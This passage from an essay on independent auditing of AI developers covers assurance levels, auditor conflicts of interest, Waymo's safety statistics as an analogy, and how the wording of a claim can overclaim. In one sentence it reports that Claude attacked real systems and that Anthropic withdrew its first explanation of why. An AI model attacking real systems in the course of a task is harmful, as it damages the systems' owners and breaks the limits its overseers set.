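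The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much an audit relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as the starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more access and less trust, and they want the most advanced companies to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to the model.

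Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, which would probably include METR's free use of OpenAI's models, and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They want to prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and they want a separate body to supervise auditors.

Self-checking has advantages because the developer already has the logs, knows what each field means and can test a new version on the day it is ready. Anthropic could rerun its own models after its incidents, whereas METR's team couldn't rerun the main model at OpenAI. Outside audits cost money, take scarce experts away from other work and give more people access to private data. A developer's own check can also produce unwelcome results, as when Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of why Claude had attacked real systems.

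These are good reasons for developers to do most of the searching, but they don't make a developer's favourable verdict as credible as an outsider's. Waymo's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. The company does the expensive work and publishes enough for others to repeat the calculation, which allowed three researchers at other institutions to recount the crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which defends the company's figures, quotes an interviewee who concedes that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo".

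AI developers can't simply copy this, because transcripts, unlike crash reports, contain customers' files and messages. An outside auditor could instead define the violations, draw the runs at random from the full list and recheck a share of the developer's labels at the developer's offices. That would take far less work than reading everything again. It would also remove much of the conflict of interest, but an auditor who studies one company's log would still have data from only one project.

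### One result in four wordings

Waymo's result could appear in any of these forms:

| Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Through June 2026, on surface streets in five US urban areas, Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than its adjusted human benchmark." | Supported. It states the place, period, outcome and benchmark. |
| "Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate." | Supported, as long as the cars and the streets stay much the same. |
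| "Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers." | Overclaims. It also covers freeways, snow, deaths and cities where Waymo has never driven. |
| "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers." | Overclaims further. The data come from one company. |

The second wording has "fewer" instead of "82% fewer" because the exact percentage depends on the benchmark. Waymo and the IIHS researchers used very different benchmarks but agree on the direction.

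In much of the public argument, people mix up these wordings. The Argument's headline is the claim in the third row with "absolutely" added. Bloomberg's headline is a question about autonomous vehicles in general, the subject of the fourth row, followed by the answer "We Don't Know". As worded, the two headlines don't contradict each other.

The developer of a coding agent might have 3,000 independent runs from one company, with no violations found in any of them. If the judge misses no violations, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate at that company is below 1 in 1,000. The developer needs logs from other companies before extending the claim to them.
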